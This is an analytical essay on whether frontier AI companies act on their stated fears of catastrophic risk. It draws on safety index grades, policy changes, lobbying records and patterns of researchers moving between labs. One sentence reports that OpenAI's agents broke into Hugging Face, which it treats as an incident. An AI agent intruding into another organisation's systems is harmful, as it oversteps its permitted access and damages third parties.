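The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey sent to them, and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators however they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers (a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

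| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

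Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, behind the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The overall grade is a weak measure of whether a company acts on a fear of catastrophe. Only the existential safety domain directly covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control, and Anthropic and OpenAI tie there at D+. Anthropic's overall lead comes more from its governance, its openness and its record on current harms, a domain that includes watermarks and user privacy.

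The information-sharing domain also gives companies credit for what they say. Its indicators include how openly leaders discuss extreme risks and whether they endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement on superintelligence. Counting those would be circular in a test of whether companies act on their stated views, but leaving the domain out doesn't change the companies' order. The letter grades in the other five domains average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI.

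The graders weren't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers are well known for worrying about it. Mistral, the French developer that came last, complained that the method penalizes companies whose customers download a model and choose their own safeguards. The complaint hardly applies to Meta, whose model in the index, Muse Spark, is closed.

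The institute admits that it had to assume the companies' official reports were truthful, and that it can't easily tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. xAI didn't answer the survey, which may have lowered its grades, but its safety framework sets no numerical limits and would probably have scored badly anyway.

The reviewers found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did less about safety than their statements suggested. They thought Google's political conduct didn't match what Hassabis says, and they couldn't tell which internal body could halt a release against the executives' wishes. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

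### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first of these companies to publish a policy that tied the development of its models to safety conditions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that commitment.

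Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a long post on its website, which gave three reasons:

- Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
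- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political mood had turned against regulation.
- One company can't put the strictest safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research organization, has described a level of security meant to keep the most capable states from stealing a model, and says it is "currently not possible".

Semafor reported a blunter explanation. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

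The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals aren't binding. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months and lets outsiders review some of them. METR's review of the August report included criticism.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them. Admitting that it didn't expect to keep the promise was more honest. But it made the change before its models reached the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep, and a promise doesn't restrain a company that drops it once it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think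 it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

The change fits Amodei's stated view that if one company pauses alone, the only result is a new leader. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen them further. If each company will stop only when the others do, they can all follow their policies and still pass the danger point. This is a good argument for the outside verification Amodei now wants, and a reason not to rely on any company's policy until that verification exists.

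Amodei said in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He did not name a test result that would convince the company of this, so outsiders have no way to hold it to that statement.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also say the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". The statement drew more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

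The accusation about racing is accurate, and Anthropic hardly denies it. Like Musk when he defends founding xAI, Anthropic argues that the race would go on anyway. This defense works only if the company is much safer than its rivals. Anthropic has the best grades of the five, but a D+ for existential safety is low for a company that relies on this argument.

The signers are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because the company announced the change and explained it at length.

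The coalition's complaint about lobbying is less clear. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Yet the statement itself objects to regulation that Anthropic supposedly wanted for its own benefit. A company could do both, but the two complaints appeal to different people. The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, acknowledged that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything", so we can't infer from their signatures what they think Anthropic should do instead.

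Several signers have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf cofounded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Igor Babuschkin cofounded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. But many signers are professors of mathematics, law or philosophy with no obvious financial stake in how well Anthropic does.

David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers in the index that ranked Anthropic first, also signed, as did Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair. Signing is consistent with that ranking, because a person can think Anthropic is the safest of these companies and still not consider it safe.

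### Three designs for a regulator

In June and July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three want outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and all want the United States to lead. Axios compares the plans by the existing institutions they resemble:

- **Amodei** wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It could block the release of a dangerous model from its first day.
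- **Hassabis** wants a standards body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers police themselves under federal supervision. AI companies would pay for it, and its reviews would be voluntary at first. They could later become a condition of selling in the American market.
- **Altman** wants an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and those that complied would gain access to frontier models and markets.

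Amodei's plan fits his fears best. Someone who expects a dangerous model soon should want an authority that can block it immediately. Voluntary reviews can't stop a company that ignores them, so Hassabis's plan looks slow for someone who warned in October that bigger incidents could come within a year or two. But the industry is more likely to accept his plan. Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent", and Altman and Musk also praised it, so Hassabis might get a weaker oversight body before Amodei gets a strong one.

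Altman's plan depends on other countries needing American models. That need became less certain in the same month, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model near the frontier that anyone can download. The plan would also make OpenAI's products part of the reward for good behavior.

Critics worry that all three plans could lead to regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while a startup would have to build all of that. All three men propose limiting the rules to the most powerful models, which would exempt most small companies at first, but a small company about to catch up with the leaders would have to comply.

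### Bills and campaign money

A plan for an agency that doesn't exist yet is easy to support. Companies reveal more when legislators are about to vote on a particular bill. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required risk assessments before deployment, among other binding safety rules. Its successor, SB 53, is mainly about transparency, and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The Illinois bill SB 315 requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute records these positions:

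| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Should federal law override state AI laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then cautiously supported it | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed this in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | Endorsed | Supported this |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group | Asked for federal leadership |
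| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through a trade group | Supported this |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No public position | No public position | No public position |

A trade group's position is weak evidence about any one of its members. OpenAI took no formal position on SB 53, but it wrote to California's governor asking the state to align with federal and global rules instead of adding its own. The reviewers treated that letter as opposition. Anthropic has also said it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state ones.

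Anthropic's record fits Amodei's views reasonably well. Google's record fits Hassabis's views badly, which is more evidence that he doesn't control the parent company's politics. Musk supported SB 1047 in a post on X, but the institute found no public position from xAI on any of the later bills. That is surprisingly little from someone who thinks there may be a 20% chance of annihilation. OpenAI opposed a safety bill in 2024 and endorsed one in 2026, much as Altman's public tone changed, though the reviewers complained that the company had backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month. Meta's opposition fits Zuckerberg's argument that customers and lawsuits already give companies enough reason to be careful.

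Companies and their executives are also paying to influence elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cofounded a rival group, Leading the Future, with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026. The amount it raised includes money from all its donors, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's donation.

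Leading the Future campaigns against "burdensome regulation", which the institute reports includes safety testing before release and rules on liability. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is helping to pay for this campaign, even though Altman, the company's chief executive, has asked for independent testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any such group, and Brockman may mainly object to each state writing its own rules. But he and Altman proposed in November that companies show their safeguards are adequate, and it's hard to see how companies could do that without testing.

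### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent company signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Pichai and Brockman attended the meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

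That month Amodei had called for limits on the speed of AI development, and Zuckerberg had replied that the industry didn't need to coordinate. Both could sign the accord because it didn't require them to settle that disagreement. Amodei was already inviting outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Zuckerberg had said any company could do the same without waiting for its rivals. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

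Signing a document is evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would have refused to sign. Every company signed this one, so the signatures don't help us tell their views apart. That could change if the government makes the terms binding, because the companies would then have a reason to fight over the details. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this option.

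### Who gains from alarm?

Critics give several reasons why a company might exaggerate the danger of its own product. Warnings may impress customers and investors, because a machine that could threaten humanity sounds capable of handling office work. They may also lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and distract people from harms that AI is already causing.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, pointed out that September's warnings came shortly before the midterm elections and while both companies were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's sale that November raised more than $81 billion, enough to be a motive. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that companies are more comfortable discussing extinction than the military systems that already use AI to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf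 of the AI Now Institute similarly thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the everyday failures of chatbots.

Anthropic's prospectus counts against the idea that fear sells the product. It was the document written most directly for investors, and Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic pitched recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage. If so, the company was promoting what its AI can do and playing down the danger.

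The explanation about rules is more plausible, partly because it doesn't assume anyone is lying. Amodei can sincerely want a testing agency and also benefit from one. But the agency would barely hold back OpenAI, Google or Meta, which can afford to comply. It would mostly burden startups and the developers of open models. According to Axios, Amodei has also asked for tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese companies build powerful open models. Those models compete with Anthropic's on price.

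Shoker and Khlaaf are right that attention is limited, and the AP notes that companies have an awkward record on the harms they'd rather not discuss. But this argument is about which risks should get attention first, and AI could both kill people in wars today and escape human control later.

### Who gains from calm?

People who play down the danger have financial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that AI models run on. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) points out that every downloaded copy of an open model needs chips, so Nvidia's market grows as open models spread beyond the largest American cloud companies. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open models of its own. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, launched the open letter urging Washington not to restrict open models.

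Meta had a similar reason to like open models. A company that is behind loses little by giving its model away, and doing so makes it harder for the leaders to charge for theirs. In July Zuckerberg complained of "regulatory capture" and doubted that the leading companies wanted an open model to succeed. Il Foglio noted that Meta had just released a closed model and had cited security as the reason.

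The case for open models can be sound even if the companies making it profit from them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, access restrictions kept Hugging Face from getting help from the best closed models, so it used open ones to repair its defenses. This is evidence that open models can help defenders. Amodei denies that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and one incident isn't enough to show whether he is right.

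Some companies have interests on both sides. A reader of Obsolete's 2024 essay on the "doomsday narrative" quoted a paper about Microsoft's connections. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had argued against regulating open models, while Microsoft's partner OpenAI had argued that the most powerful models shouldn't be open. Each position suited the company that took it. OpenAI has since taken both sides itself, backing the open-models letter and the July statement on pacing.

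It's hard to explain the companies' views on a slowdown by their business interests. Being behind, for example, can explain both support and opposition, so it doesn't really explain either. Critics say Anthropic wants a slowdown because it's ahead and wants to stay there. OpenAI and xAI could want one because they're behind and want the leader to wait. Meta is also behind, but it could oppose a slowdown because it needs time to catch up.

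### Early views, costs and private remarks

A better test of sincerity is whether people held a view before they could profit from it. Shane Legg gave his estimate of extinction risk in 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind. Musk was warning about AI by 2014. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to Obsolete. His optimism about companies suggests he wasn't terrified, but he had no chatbot to sell at the time. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product, he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct.

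Zuckerberg also dismissed fears of an AI takeover years before Meta released its open language models. In 2016, an interviewer asked him whether such fears were valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". But his company already had something at stake. Cade Metz writes in his account of Zuckerberg's 2014 dinner with Musk that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to get the impression that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI.

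The early views probably also shaped the companies, because people who thought AI could transform or destroy the world were more likely to found companies to build it. Their warnings may therefore have led to the business instead of the other way round. That makes the warnings more likely to be sincere, though it doesn't show that they are correct.

Some companies and employees have made real sacrifices for their views. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost the contract. OpenAI paused some of its training, Meta delayed its Muse agent for months, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before he owned any of its shares. These sacrifices were modest by the industry's standards. Anthropic's $20 million political donation was about one four-thousandth of what it raised in its share sale. The Pentagon dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons rather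 than loss of control, and the institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic's other military work. The greatest sacrifice would be to stop while rivals continue, and four of the companies have weakened their promises to do that.

Judging executives' sincerity by what they give up is unfair to those who think the risk is low, because they have no reason to give anything up. Zuckerberg's refusal to slow down is what you'd expect if he means what he says.

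Private remarks would be the best evidence, but most of those we have are second-hand. Coxon said executives sound calmer in public than in private, and an anonymous employee told Obsolete the founders' concern was usually genuine. Obsolete also cites several sources who say Google cofounder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and regards efforts to prevent it as "sentimental nonsense". If the warnings were only marketing, we'd expect to hear of executives who privately laugh at the fears they express in public, but none of these accounts describes one.

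### What a motive can't tell you

Even a company that warns purely for profit may be warning about something real. A bit of probability shows what a motive does and doesn't change. When you hear a statement, you should update your estimate of the danger like this:

new odds = old odds × P(statement | danger is real) / P(statement | danger isn't real)

Suppose you start with a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9, and an executive would warn you 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. A warning then triples the odds to 3 to 9, which raises your estimate to 25%. But if the executive has so much to gain from warning you that they would do it 90% of the time either way, your estimate stays at 10%.

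A company's motive to warn can make its warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety. Someone who learns that Anthropic profits from alarm should therefore go back to what they believed about the risk before they heard from Anthropic.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If an honest executive would reassure you 90% of the time when there was no danger and 30% of the time when there was, hearing reassurance should lower your estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 4%. If Meta or Nvidia would reassure you in either case, your estimate should not change. Each side has a motive, so neither can show how large the risk is by pointing to the other's.

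Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight than those that serve it. Zuckerberg gains little by admitting that AI could put humanity "in peril", so that admission is more informative than his assurances. If Anthropic benefits from alarm, there is also reason to give extra weight to its employee Jeremy Hadfield, who wrote that the pace of development wasn't yet dangerous.

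## Do researchers move to companies that share their view of the risk?

Some clearly do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they didn't trust its leaders with a dangerous technology, and several of OpenAI's alignment researchers followed them about three and a half years later. But researchers worried about the risk have also moved to OpenAI and Meta, or stopped working for AI companies. Most moves in the industry probably have little to do with views of the risk.

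Sorting, in which people with similar views end up at the same company, affects how much an outsider can learn from a difference between companies. If Anthropic's staff became worried after seeing its unreleased models, their worry is evidence about the models, but if they were already worried and chose Anthropic for that reason, it is mostly evidence about who applies there.

### Four causes of a difference

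The staff of one company may be more worried about catastrophic risk than the staff of another for several reasons. People may have chosen employers who shared their view, or employers may have picked applicants who agreed with them. Colleagues may have changed one another's minds after joining. People who disagreed may also have quit or been forced out.

Some simple accounting helps to separate these causes:

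change in worried staff = worried hires − worried leavers + staff who become worried − staff who stop worrying

A survey that asked the same employees the same question every year could help show whether colleagues persuade one another. You could also use it to find out whether dissenters leave, by comparing the earlier answers of people who left with those of people who stayed.

Hiring is harder to interpret, because the number of worried hires depends on both the applicants' and the employer's choices. To separate the two, you would need to know who applied, who got an offer and who turned one down. If 70% of a company's applicants are worried and so are 70% of its hires, that share reflects who chose to apply. If only 40% of the applicants are worried but they get 70% of the offers, the company is probably selecting for worry, or for some skill that worried people tend to have.

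None of the five companies has published a survey of this kind. The available evidence is individual careers and headcounts, which show where people went but not what they believed.

### Two invented companies

In a hypothetical example, companies A and B each have 100 staff, half of whom are worried about catastrophic risk. Each year, 20% of B's worried staff move to A and 20% of A's unworried staff move to B, but nobody changes their mind.

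| | Worried at A | Worried at B | Worried at A and B combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After one year | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| After two years | 68% | 32% | 50% |

After t years, the number of worried staff at A is 100 − 50 × 0.8^t, so about 95% of its staff would be worried within ten years. But a poll of all 200 people together would find 50% worried every time, so a pooled figure can't show whether sorting has happened.

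Separate figures for each company would show the difference but not its cause. If nobody moved, but 18 people at A became worried and 18 at B stopped worrying, the shares after two years would also be 68% and 32%.

The combined share of worried staff does change when people leave the industry. If 20 of B's worried staff had quit AI at the start and nobody had replaced them, the share would have fallen from 50% to 44%. A survey of the remaining staff would then show less worry across the two companies, even though nobody's views had changed.

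### The split that founded Anthropic

In December 2020, seven senior people left OpenAI at once. According to an investigation by Kevin Roose in The Atlantic, as summarized by 龙玥 in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Dario Amodei left because he didn't trust OpenAI's management, particularly Sam Altman, and not for money or rank.

Some of his complaints were about safety. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money by selling governments rights to its future AGI, and Amodei wrote to them that this would worsen an arms race. (OpenAI told The Atlantic it had never considered selling AGI to any country.) He later fought to protect a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer project that was close to building AGI, and to help that project instead. He didn't want Microsoft, which was about to invest $1 billion, to be able to stop OpenAI from keeping the promise.

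Other complaints were personal. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, Amodei tried to keep Greg Brockman off the language-model project and was angry about being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Altman once accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting against him, and the argument ended in shouting. When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman. Amodei also wrote a long memo contrasting companies built around selling products with companies built around the public good. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

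In June 2026 Amodei explained his departure more briefly, saying he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust (Business Today, 2026). Distrust is hard to separate from fear of AI, because a leader's honesty matters much more if the company might build something that kills people. But the two sides may not have disagreed much about the size of the danger, since Altman had published his own warning about superhuman AI only five years before the split. The founders of Anthropic seem to have chosen where to work based more on whom they trusted to prevent a catastrophe than on how likely they thought one was.

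### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team until they left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company then dissolved the team.

Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month to do much the same work. Of the moves between these companies, his is probably the clearest case of someone choosing an employer for its view of the risk.

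John Schulman's move is a less clear case. Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had taken over its alignment work after Leike left, joined Anthropic in August 2024. He wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research, and he said he was not leaving for lack of support at OpenAI. Departing executives often say such things out of politeness, but he stayed at Anthropic for only about six months before joining Thinking Machines, a startup that isn't known for its focus on catastrophic risk. This suggests that alignment may not have been his main reason for moving.

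Of the rest of the team, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner also went to Anthropic. Sutskever, who had joined a failed attempt in 2023 to remove Altman as chief executive, founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak, started an investment firm. Leo Gao and Bowen Baker stayed at OpenAI, and both signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. So even on a team whose members had all chosen to work on the same danger, some people who were worried about it stayed.

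OpenAI still lost many of its safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from its governance team because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was a critic's estimate, and some of those people probably left for reasons unrelated to their views on risk. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI's safety staff may have seemed less worried at the end of 2024 than at the start because the more worried people had left, even if nobody's views had changed.

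### Departures from Google, Meta and xAI

One of the earliest cases of sorting involved a whole company, DeepMind. Facebook was also interested in buying it before Google did. According to Cade Metz's book, which Transformer quotes, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were put off partly because Mark Zuckerberg "didn't share their ethical concerns" about AI.

Since then, Google's best-known safety departures have mostly been out of the industry. Geoffrey Hinton resigned at 75 and retired from corporate research. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and then DeepMind, joined the British government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Axios notes that the researchers who resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work, presumably once they owned their shares. They therefore gave up less by quitting than Jacob Coxon did, though that doesn't make them insincere.

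Yann LeCun's exit from Meta differs from the usual case because he was the company's least worried leader. He left at the end of 2025 to found a company based on his own designs, after Meta had invested heavily in the language models he considered a dead end and put a much younger executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. LeCun's disagreement with Meta was about how to build AI, but his departure still made its leadership less dismissive of catastrophic risk on average, without changing anyone's mind.

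The people who led safety work at xAI and left by February 2026 didn't publicly say they left over a disagreement about catastrophic risk. Devin Kim says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. If a court accepts his claim, his case would be an example of an employer removing a dissenter.

News reports often group such resignations together, even when the reasons differ. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* covers a group of departures in early 2026, including those of Zoë Hitzig and Mrinank Sharma. Hitzig left OpenAI mainly over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that the world was "in peril" from a whole series of connected crises, and mentioned how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. Neither resignation is good evidence of how likely the researcher thought extinction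 was.

### Counting the moves

The most widely quoted figures on talent come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyzes public LinkedIn profiles. It published them in May 2025:

| | Still employed after two years | Engineers moving to Anthropic, compared with the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | nearly 11 to 1 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 8 to 1 |
| Meta | 64% | No figure |

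The retention figure for Meta covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* adds that Anthropic's 80% covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was still small. If that group had 100 people, two more departures would have erased Anthropic's lead over DeepMind.

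The ratios are more striking, but it isn't clear exactly what they measure. SignalFire says engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI, without publishing the numbers of people involved. If it simply counted moves, company size would explain part of the gap, because OpenAI and DeepMind were both considerably larger than Anthropic at the time. Suppose one company has 400 engineers, another has 100, and each year 5% of each company's engineers move to the other. Then 20 people go one way and five go the other, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though neither group has any preference.

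SignalFire doesn't mention safety in its own explanations for Anthropic's success. It credits autonomy, flexible work, an absence of office politics over titles, and the popularity of Claude among programmers.

A year later, SignalFire (2026) gave no new company-by-company figures, but reported that the leading AI companies were coming to resemble ordinary large technology companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a more recent analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm. The firm used public information gathered in August 2026 to analyse 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

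Almost as many of these departing staff went to Meta as to Anthropic, which would be odd if worry about AI were driving the departures. DeepMind's more worried staff may have gone to Anthropic and its more relaxed staff to Meta, as in the invented example. But Zeki didn't ask anyone what they thought, and it didn't separate safety researchers from everyone else in its figures.

The same data suggest that dissenters leaving can't explain much of what Anthropic's staff believe. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for every one who left, so its range of opinion depends far more on who joins than on who leaves. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, and DeepMind's had fallen from about 12 in early 2023 to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's exact ratio is doubtful, though, because SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and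 Meta were all growing their engineering teams only two to three times as fast as they lost people.

### The moves that don't fit

Coxon's career partly fits the sorting theory. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He left the industry four months later because he objected to the AI race itself, so working at even the most worried company didn't satisfy him.

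Joe Benton also left Anthropic without disagreeing with colleagues about the danger. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) called many of them "terrified" by the systems they were building. Benton was moving to METR, the independent evaluator, believing that political will to restrain AI was unlikely while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside.

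People have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. VKTR reports that Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, did so in early 2026. Scandinaro became OpenAI's head of preparedness, who plans for severe harm from its models, and spoke publicly of a risk of "irrecoverable harm". Later that year, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit while warning that the industry was not on track to avoid a loss of control. Both were alarmed about AI when they joined OpenAI, whose leaders had until recently sounded calmer than Anthropic's.

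Lilian Weng is another awkward case. She led safety work at OpenAI before cofounding Thinking Machines. She left the startup in July 2026, saying being a cofounder was taking a toll on her health. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), she then rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the development that many safety researchers fear most.

And worried researchers remain at Meta, among them Michael Tontchev and Dawn Song, who was already concerned before joining.

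People who agree about the size of the risk can still have reasons to work in different places. Someone who believes a careful company can lead the industry to safety has a reason to join Anthropic, while someone who believes only outside pressure will work has a reason to join METR. Another person might think the least careful company needs them most. This last motive works against sorting by views on risk and makes the companies' safety teams more alike.

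### Money, computing power, location and friends

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan why they thought people had recently left. They mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, poor morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. None of these reasons is about catastrophic risk, and someone frustrated that Google is behind may well want it to move faster.

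AI companies offer researchers very large financial incentives. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI offered more stock than its competitors and let new employees take ownership of it sooner. Axios reports that some researchers expect AI to automate much of their work, so they want to earn as much as they can while their skills are scarce. Expecting rapid AI progress can therefore make someone both more worried about the technology and more eager to work for whoever pays most.

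Refusing money is better evidence of conviction. In summer 2025, Meta made offers to more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines, including one worth over $1 billion, and at first nobody accepted. Transformer suspected that they saw a lack of vision at Meta, which is different from thinking it reckless. Andrew Tulloch, one of the startup's cofounders, joined Meta that October. Anthropic kept most of the staff Meta tried to hire, even though Amodei declined to match the offers. But their Anthropic shares were rising very quickly, so staying was not much of a sacrifice.

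Computing power is harder to count as a rival explanation. Most researchers need it for any kind of work, but for safety researchers, the amount a company provides is also a sign of how seriously its leaders take the danger. When Leike complained that his team was short of computing power, he was criticizing both his working conditions and OpenAI's priorities.

Location limits how much researchers can sort themselves by their view of the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, where people can change employers without moving house and state law makes noncompete agreements largely unenforceable. DeepMind is based in London, and Fortune (2025) lists strict noncompetes among the ways companies keep researchers. Zeki found that DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26, as Anthropic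 and the French company Mistral grew there. A European who joined DeepMind in 2022 had few alternatives, so the choice is weak evidence of that person's view of the risk.

People also follow their friends. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two colleagues from the project soon joined him. If one person moves because of a belief about AI and three others go along because they like working together, a count of departures will make it look as if all four moved because of that belief.

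Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows how hard these causes can be to separate. In a 2021 report, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's character. He was worried about AI risk before he joined, so Anthropic didn't persuade him. But his old employer, a foundation that had funded much AI safety research, was cofounded by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and had joined Anthropic earlier that year. Carlsmith's beliefs and professional connections both gave him reasons to join Anthropic, and the company had good reason to want him to help shape its AI's values.

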